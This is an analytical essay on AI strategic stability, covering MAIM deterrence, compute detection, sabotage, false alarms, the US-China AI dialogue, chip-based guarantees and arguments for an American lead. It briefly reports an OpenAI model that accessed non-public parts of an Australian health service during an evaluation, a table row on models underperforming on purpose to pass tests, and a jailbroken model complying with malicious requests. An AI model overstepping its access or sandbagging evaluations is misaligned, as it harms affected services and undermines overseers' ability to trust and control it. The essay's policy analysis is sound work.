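*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the threatened responses as a ladder that rises from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

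Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss this ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not hardening them against sabotage. Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

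The advice against hardening reverses nuclear strategy, in which a secure second strike makes both sides safer. MAIM treats the AI project as the threat, so the project has to stay vulnerable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points and find it weaker on all of them, including the victim's ability to identify its attacker and to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM requires neither ability. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the United States did not wait for Iran to attack. This answers those two points well, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, no matter who would sabotage it.

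The scheme still depends on four pieces of knowledge:

- whether a rival's project exists
- how close it is to a dangerous lead
- whether sabotage would stop it
- whether the rival believes all this

### Finding the project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. That is true of the biggest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. An automated classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site that draws about 1 megawatt has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one that draws about 0.1 megawatts fits in a 12-metre container.

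These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. That is more than the central estimate for Huawei's whole site at Horinger. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but about a million could remain untraced.

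Inspections would help a great deal if governments allowed enough of them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret American network of 130 small sites with 16 chips each, hidden among 235,000 buildings that could hold such a site. Inspectors who chose buildings at random would need about 5,400 visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the sites. The secret training run would take two years, so they would need to make about 2,700 visits a year, compared with the 18 a year that New START allowed.

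Spying could fill some of the gaps, but Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States has at least a dozen frontier developers, some working across many sites. Chinese companies are probably harder for foreign agencies to penetrate. Espionage can also provoke the rival, because a spy who can judge a project's progress can often also steal its secrets.

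### Judging how close it is

A rival may know where a data centre is but not what its models can do. Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, compute and data centres as signs of progress, when a new algorithm or a way of learning from less data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. An analyst who saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service could make the opposite mistake and conclude that it was about to build a superintelligence.

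An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute expresses doubt that the first superintelligence will leave a trace comparable to that of a nuclear test. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with this evidence, the essay recounts, some senior American officials refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over.

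Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line that would justify sabotage. They think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation entirely on its own. They expect this process to take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. MIRI objects that it could happen too fast for anyone to respond. For example, a state that needs two months to notice the process and one to prepare an attack would have three months left if the process takes six months, but would be too late if it takes three weeks.

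A more basic problem is that AI is taking over research gradually. In October 2026, people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind. If that share falls to 50 per cent, then 20, then 5, no single step obviously justifies an attack. A rival would also know the share only if the company published it or spies found out. Negotiators could set the line at 5 per cent, but a company could stay above it by having staff approve changes they had barely read.

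AI researchers see the same difficulty. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them and found them divided over red lines. One interviewee, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Seventeen expected companies and governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If so, rivals could not test the models most relevant to MAIM.

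Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But hackers who black out a country know they have attacked it, whereas an AI company might cross a vague line without realising it, since developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

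Michael Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts that there is a threshold to find. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, a state would struggle to choose when to attack, but it would also have less reason to attack, because no single step would let its rival dominate it.

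### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja list several weak points in modern AI development: lax security at most laboratories, enormous data centres, and supply chains for AI hardware that a powerful state could block for months or years. MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers can restart a training run from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped the other's progress.

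Sabotage that only delays the leader could still let a follower catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and loses two months of work to sabotage twice a year. It makes eight months of progress each year while the follower makes twelve, so the follower catches up after 18 months. But if the leader sabotages the follower just as effectively, the gap stays at six months and both sides move more slowly.

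Physical attacks could do more damage, but Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit that many, because computing power is concentrated, but owners would have a strong reason to spread their chips among more sites if sabotage became a serious danger.

Relative AI capability also matters to MAIM, even though the proposal is supposed to work without parity. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that projects may become so resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage that only missiles could stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. A leader whose AI is better at defending networks may be the first to have projects that resistant. Its AI may also be better at attack, as the best American models were in the hacking tests of 2026.

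The follower cannot easily prove that its sabotage would work, because revealing an exploit lets the leader patch it. If the follower keeps the method secret, the leader may dismiss the threat.

Some strategists would rather make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr recommends concealing, dispersing and defending them, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Under MAIM, a rival might interpret these precautions as preparation for a bid to dominate, so a government that buried a data centre to protect it could provoke an attack.

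### Whether the rival believes the threat

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, there is a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the chance that MAIM works as described:

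0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. The estimates are one person's judgements, but they help separate the unknowns. China's expectations depend partly on whether its leaders believe today's methods can lead to superintelligence, and Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical of this than influential Americans. China might also expect its nuclear weapons to protect it, or expect to copy American advances quickly enough. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff because earlier "final warnings" led to nothing.

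Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could deter China from carrying out the sabotage. China might decide that the risk of a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack was worse than the risk of American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes will change as governments grasp the danger. They say that intelligence agencies are already tasked with spying on rivals and preparing attacks on their technology, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that MAIM would still help if a rival pressed on, because the rival would use up money and effort defending against sabotage and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings.

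A rival's intentions are hard to learn. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that privately knows whether it would abuse a decisive advantage. The follower sees only what the leader does to signal restraint and must decide whether to fight before the advantage arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that promises would not help because American assurances would not reassure Russia, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

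Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it can detect only through those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest starting with espionage and adding verification later. American and Soviet arms control did develop in roughly this order, but satellites could already count the missile silos that the first agreement limited. Rivals do not yet have a comparable way to tell how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI.

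### False alarms and misses

A state threatening sabotage would need very accurate intelligence to know when to act. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive lead, and an intelligence agency wrongly classifies 10 per cent of dangerous rivals as safe and 10 per cent of safe rivals as dangerous. In 10,000 such cases, 500 rivals would be dangerous and 9,500 would not. The agency would raise 450 correct alarms and 950 false ones, so 32 per cent of its alarms would be correct (450 ÷ 1,400). It would also miss 50 dangerous projects.

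| Agency's error rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed dangers | Chance an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 100 | 17% |
| 10% | 450 | 950 | 50 | 32% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 25 | 50% |
| 1% | 495 | 95 | 5 | 84% |

Most alarms are false unless the error rate is below 5 per cent, because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones. The starting probability of an intelligence explosion matters as much as the quality of the intelligence. With a 10 per cent error rate, an alarm would be right 8 per cent of the time if the starting probability were 1 per cent, and 75 per cent of the time if it were 25 per cent. Two governments could therefore read the same report and reach opposite conclusions because they started with different estimates of that probability.

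Agencies also report repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely over time. If an agency reported every month on a harmless rival, and its errors were independent, a 10 per cent error rate would mean a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A 1 per cent error rate would mean an 11 per cent chance. Real errors are rarely independent. During the missile gap, for example, the US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were too high for years. Arnold points out that states under MAIM would also want to look weaker than they were, so deception would cause more misses.

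Whether a government should act on an alarm depends on what it stands to lose. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *s* the chance that sabotage works, *L* the loss from being dominated and *k* the expected cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *k*

If *L* is 100, a covert cyberattack that costs 2 and works 30 per cent of the time is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 7 per cent. A missile strike that costs 60 and works 90 per cent of the time is worthwhile only once *p* exceeds about 67 per cent. At every error rate in the table, an alarm would justify the cyberattack, but it would justify the missile strike only if the agency's error rate were below about 2.6 per cent. This supports the idea of a ladder, because a government can start with a low-cost action such as a cyberattack while its evidence is weak.

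But Hendrycks and colleagues believe that survival is at stake. If *L* is 1,000, the missile strike becomes worthwhile when *p* reaches 7 per cent, so every alarm in the table would justify it, including those that are wrong five times out of six. The cyberattack would be worthwhile even before an alarm. Leaders who accepted the case for MAIM more fully would therefore be willing to attack on weaker evidence.

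Better sensors could reduce the errors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips can detect training disguised as ordinary model use, in most cases within a day. But a rival would need to have the meter installed, and it would show that training was happening, not what the new model could do. Much of the computing in an intelligence recursion would also go to running AI models as researchers, which might look like ordinary use.

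Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause war, but argue that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They are right that rivals could panic without it. But MAIM would encourage rivals to prepare attacks and leave their own projects exposed, which would make it easier to act on a false alarm. Whether it reduced the danger overall would depend on whether the warnings and inspections were in place before such alarms occurred.

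Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Such a spiral seems less likely here than in Schelling's gunfight, since wrecking a rival's data centre does not usually stop the rival from wrecking yours.

### A threshold that depends on a ratio

MAIM would avoid some of the problems of measuring parity. China and the United States would each only have to recognise when the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. They would not have to agree whether the lag was four months or seven, or how to weigh skill in mathematics against skill in hacking.

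That still requires a comparison. Delaney points out that no fixed level of AI would bring American supremacy, because China would be fairly safe if its own AI stayed nearly as good. A state is in danger when its AI falls too far behind its rival's, so the threshold has to be a ratio between the two, which MAIM was supposed to make it unnecessary to measure. A government would also have to forecast whether the gap was about to grow, which is harder than measuring it. The margin of error in CAISI's scores could hide a 10 per cent change in the American lead over a year.

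The two sides would need to agree on much of this. If Beijing thought the dangerous point was near and Washington thought it was years away, American companies could provoke an attack by continuing what they regarded as ordinary research. Uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all of China's small nuclear force helped to protect it, but under MAIM, uncertainty about a rival's progress can be a reason to attack.

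MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage that is easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. But this limit would also stop a great deal of harmless AI, and developers could do steadily more below it as algorithms improved. It would amount to a treaty on chips enforced by sabotage, and governments would again have to agree on how to count the chips.

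MAIM is most plausible against a project that needs a huge new data centre, which satellites could find long before it was finished. But an intelligence recursion might not need a new building, because it could begin when a company gave the models in its existing data centres more of its research to do. A rival watching from outside might not see any change.

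## Proposals to share information, guarantee a balance or keep a lead

When an AI company uses its own models to do more of its research, a rival government may find out only from spies or from the company's government. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other a little more about their AI, starting with accidents. Some researchers would go further and build guarantees of a balance into AI chips. Anthropic instead wants an American lead of one to two years.

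### The dialogue agreed in September

The two governments first discussed AI within their trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both official texts. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it. Trump's officials apply the term to AI in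 general, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot.

The governments also described the agenda differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the dialogue in a list with tariff cuts and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The list's first item is a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Here "strategic stability" describes the whole relationship, a much broader meaning than American strategists give the term.

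It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to other officials, Wallstreetcn reported. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, a photo caption in the Chinese opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still gave November as the date of the next session. The technical talks Rubio mentioned might satisfy the American wording, since they happened "by" November, but the Chinese wording requires an exchange during the month.

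Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how such a pledge would work.

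### What a warning channel can do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Lonergan does not count them as arms control because they include no verification or enforcement.

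The United States and the Soviet Union took many such steps. They opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range missile. Both sides could tell when the launch rule applied, because a launch is a distinct event that the other side's satellites can see.

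An AI incident is much harder to define. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It also reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American agency, Washington might see it as an attack, while Beijing might not know that anything had happened.

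Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. The list is sensible, but the two governments may disagree on what counts as a major risk. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a danger to the ruling party's security as well as to international security, so Beijing might want reports about a model that spreads political criticism.

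The channel also depends on honest reporting. Suppose that of 100 serious intrusions by a rival's AI, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. If the rival reports every accident and falsely reports 10 of the attacks as accidents, two in three notices are true (20 ÷ 30). If it falsely reports 40, only one in three is true (20 ÷ 60). Even an honest government may hesitate to report an accident, because admitting that a model escaped its controls reveals that the government has a model capable of escaping them.

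A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the message never reached the crews.

Lonergan argues that these arrangements would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them. A working channel could prevent a war from starting because one side misread an accident, but it could do little about Fearon's commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side misunderstands the other. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the contest for supremacy, and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

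### Chips that enforce a balance

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a way to limit the contest itself. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would track how the owner used the chip. The owner could then prove to outsiders that a training run had stayed below an agreed number of operations, or that a data centre was not running AI, while keeping other details private.

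The simpler version of the device only verifies whether the chip's owner is following the rules. An owner who wants to break them can stop reporting, and other countries then have to decide how to respond. The stronger version also enforces the rules, so the chip will not run a forbidden job even if someone has smuggled it abroad.

Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their solutions is to fit two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and lock the chip whenever their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a government had tampered with *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

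1 − 0.999^*n*

If one device in 1,000 is sampled at random, the chance of catching at least one compromised device is 63 per cent when 1,000 are compromised and almost 100 per cent when 10,000 are. A secret training run needs many chips, so sampling would be a good defence against it. Stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which the sample would have a one in 1,000 chance of catching. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other defences, such as cameras in the factories and random allocation of chips to buyers.

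They distinguish two promises that governments could make with such chips. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets one state pull ahead but assures the others that its AI will not threaten their independence, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The table lists what someone would have to measure for each guarantee.

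| Guarantee | What someone has to measure | What could happen if the measurement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal limits on training | Operations used in each training run | One side trains a larger model in secret |
| Equal limits on total compute | Chips in every data centre | One side runs more copies from hidden sites |
| Equal limits on capability | Test scores that a developer cannot rig | A model that did badly on purpose passes |
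| Shared models | Whether the leader has shared its best one | The leader keeps a stronger model for itself |
| Joint approval | Whether a training run pushes the frontier | A dangerous run goes ahead, or a harmless one stops |
| Sovereignty | Whether any research threatens nuclear forces | The follower loses its deterrent without warning |

Even with accurate measurement, a limit on training does not fully prevent a state from gaining a lead, because algorithms keep improving. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more total compute could use the surplus to find better algorithms, with AI doing much of the research, and so move ahead while keeping every training run under the limit.

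### Sharing a model, or blocking one

Sharing models would address differences in algorithms as well as chips. A leader could send its model to devices in the rival's country that run it but prevent anyone from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The rival could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back. In the strictest version, a chip would not deploy a new model until it had confirmation that the other side had received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party to hold the model as an intermediary. They think it more likely that governments would expect each other to share, perhaps at a market price, and put other kinds of pressure on any that did not.

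Two countries with the same model would still be unequal if one had far more chips. The follower would also have to check that it had received the leader's best model. In December 2026 it would have had good reason to wonder, because OpenAI and Anthropic had just used unreleased models to find weaknesses in encryption.

Joint approval gives the follower more control. The simplest method is an operating licence that each bloc has to keep renewing for the other's chips. If licences lasted 30 days and expired evenly over the month, half the chips would stop within 15 days of a refusal. Aarne and Petrie think this power would help lagging states bargain for the leader to slow down or share, though they don't expect states to use it regularly. They compare it to a less explosive version of MAIM.

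The comparison is fair, and the veto is better than sabotage in some ways. The follower would know that its threat worked, would not need to find a secret flaw in the leader's defences, and would kill nobody. But the veto would give more leverage to whichever country depended less on AI. If losing its AI would cost the leader 30 per cent of its income and the follower 10 per cent, the follower would have less to lose from a shutdown, so it could threaten one over trade or Taiwan as well as over a dangerous training run. A veto on particular training runs would be safer but harder to implement, and someone would have to judge which runs were new enough to matter.

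Much of this technology does not exist. Companies already sell security processors with some of the necessary features, and open-source projects have published designs that governments could adapt. Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial versions to be too weak for rivals to rely on, because their makers designed them quickly and for lower stakes. The enclosure would probably need a new design, since engineers cannot prove that a physical barrier is secure in the way they can sometimes prove that software is correct. A determined developer could also cheat on any existing capability test.

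Chips already in use are a further problem because they lack the device. If the world's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the old chips would make up about 9 per cent of the total after two years (1 ÷ 3.3²). They would still provide as much compute as the whole world had when the rule began, and better algorithms would have made that compute more useful. Governments would have to register or retire most of those chips before they could rely on the system.

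### Guaranteeing sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie think a balance-of-power guarantee would require a leader to give up or share a large advantage. The two sides would also have to agree what the balance should be. A sovereignty guarantee would require less. A leader could promise not to develop technology that would defeat nuclear deterrents, such as very advanced missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 contained a promise of this kind, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

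Banning a technology that everyone can foresee is feasible, but guarding against one that nobody has thought of yet is harder, because checking for it would mean monitoring a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such monitoring may be less impossible than it sounds if AI systems on guaranteed chips eventually do most of the research, but they accept that it would be very intrusive.

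Timing is also a problem, because a follower that accepted such a promise would let the leader go on improving. By the time an unforeseen weapon became possible, the follower would be far behind in technology and wealth and have little left to bargain with. It might therefore prefer to insist on equality while it could still cause trouble.

### Showing that a lead is harmless

*Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways the United States could reassure its adversaries even if it gained a decisive advantage. They fear an attack on their country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The paper gives two reasons why they might not believe an American promise. The first is the shift in power. A president who breaks a public promise damages their reputation, but an aggressive president who values that loss at 50 and trampling at 1,000 would make the promise and then break it. The second is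 that intentions change. By the time the advantage arrives, the president who made the promise may have left office or come to enjoy the power.

These objections are strongest if the adversary is certain that the United States will get such an advantage. In practice it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Americans would use it to trample anyone. Suppose China would start a preventive war if it put the chance of being trampled above 10 per cent. It gives the first condition a probability of 50 per cent, the second 40 per cent and the third 80 per cent:

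0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16 per cent

China would then attack. The United States would only have to bring the last figure below 50 per cent to prevent this, but if China were certain about the first two, the United States would have to bring it below 10 per cent.

One of the milder suggestions in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. China would have trouble verifying that this had been done, because it could not inspect the models that the American government used in secret. It would miss its last chance to act if it judged American intentions too kindly, but too harsh a judgment might lead it to start an unnecessary war. For the hardest cases, the paper proposes what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible.

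Anthropic tested unilateral restraint on a small scale in late 2026. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model do what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

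The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of its length. If the estimate is right, one laboratory cannot slow progress at the frontier much while its competitors carry on, though six weeks may still be enough to fix real problems in its own model.

The delay is weaker evidence on whether restraint could reassure a rival. Amodei announced it for safety reasons, and a company cannot promise what its government will do. Beijing may see little difference between the company and the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's successes as part of American state power. China also could not easily confirm the delay from satellite photographs.

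### The case for a lasting American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published six months before the delay, argues that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. It proposes tightening controls on chips, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, and speeding up the adoption of AI in democracies.

Anthropic supports keeping a lead mainly because AI could let authoritarian governments watch and punish their populations without the many people this has always required. The company also expects the leading country to set the rules for everyone else. It says that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to gain deeper access to American infrastructure.

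Another argument for a lead is that companies in a close race have less time for safety testing, and governments are reluctant to regulate them. The November delay helps to show why the length of the lead matters. A six-week pause by every American laboratory would use up about a third of a four-month lead but only 6 per cent of a 24-month one. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese companies would be as careful if they led. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

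Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would gain from the policies it recommends. Some of its claims also look too strong. It expects new AI capabilities to reach the battlefield in "weeks, not years", yet the Pentagon needed more than six months just to replace Claude.

The target of a 12-to-24-month lead is also ambitious. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the growth assumptions that turn today's sevenfold gap into a lag of 10 to 12 months, an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of 13 to 15 months, and a 24-month lead would require an advantage of roughly 50 to 90 times. If controls stopped Chinese compute from growing at all, however, an elevenfold advantage would give a lead of about 28 months. The same calculation has so far overestimated China's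 lag.

### Why the follower might not wait

The usual objection to widening the lead is that it gives the follower a reason to act before the lead has grown. Aarne and Petrie warn that feedback loops in AI could tempt states to pre-empt a rival or take reckless risks to keep up. China could act early without going to war, for example by stockpiling chips, stealing model weights, cutting off rare earths or sabotaging data centres. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that researchers disagree dramatically about the chance of a preventive war, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who put it highest.

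Anthropic could reply that a close race is also dangerous, and that neither side can win the contest for good. If so, a follower has less to fear from falling behind. But *2028* also argues that an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead, and it urges Washington to use a window of opportunity that may close. A Chinese official who believed this would conclude that China had the same window to prevent that lead, and would have more reason to try the longer the lead was expected to last.

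By Powell's reasoning, the danger depends on how fast power shifts compared with the losses both sides would avoid by keeping the peace. Nuclear war would destroy so much that even a large shift might not make fighting worthwhile, as long as China's missiles stayed safe from attack. An American lead would therefore be less dangerous with a convincing guarantee of sovereignty, though the United States would have to accept limits on the military uses of AI that matter most to China.

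Washington would also have to measure its lead before it could use it. If it believed it was 12 months ahead and stopped for six months to make its models safer, but its true lead was five months, China would be a month ahead by the end. If Washington instead underestimated its lead, laboratories that thought they were barely ahead might skip safety tests they had plenty of time to run. China would have to forecast the lead as well as measure it. If its leaders took the goal of a 24-month lead seriously, they could decide to strike early, even if the lead would never have grown beyond seven months.
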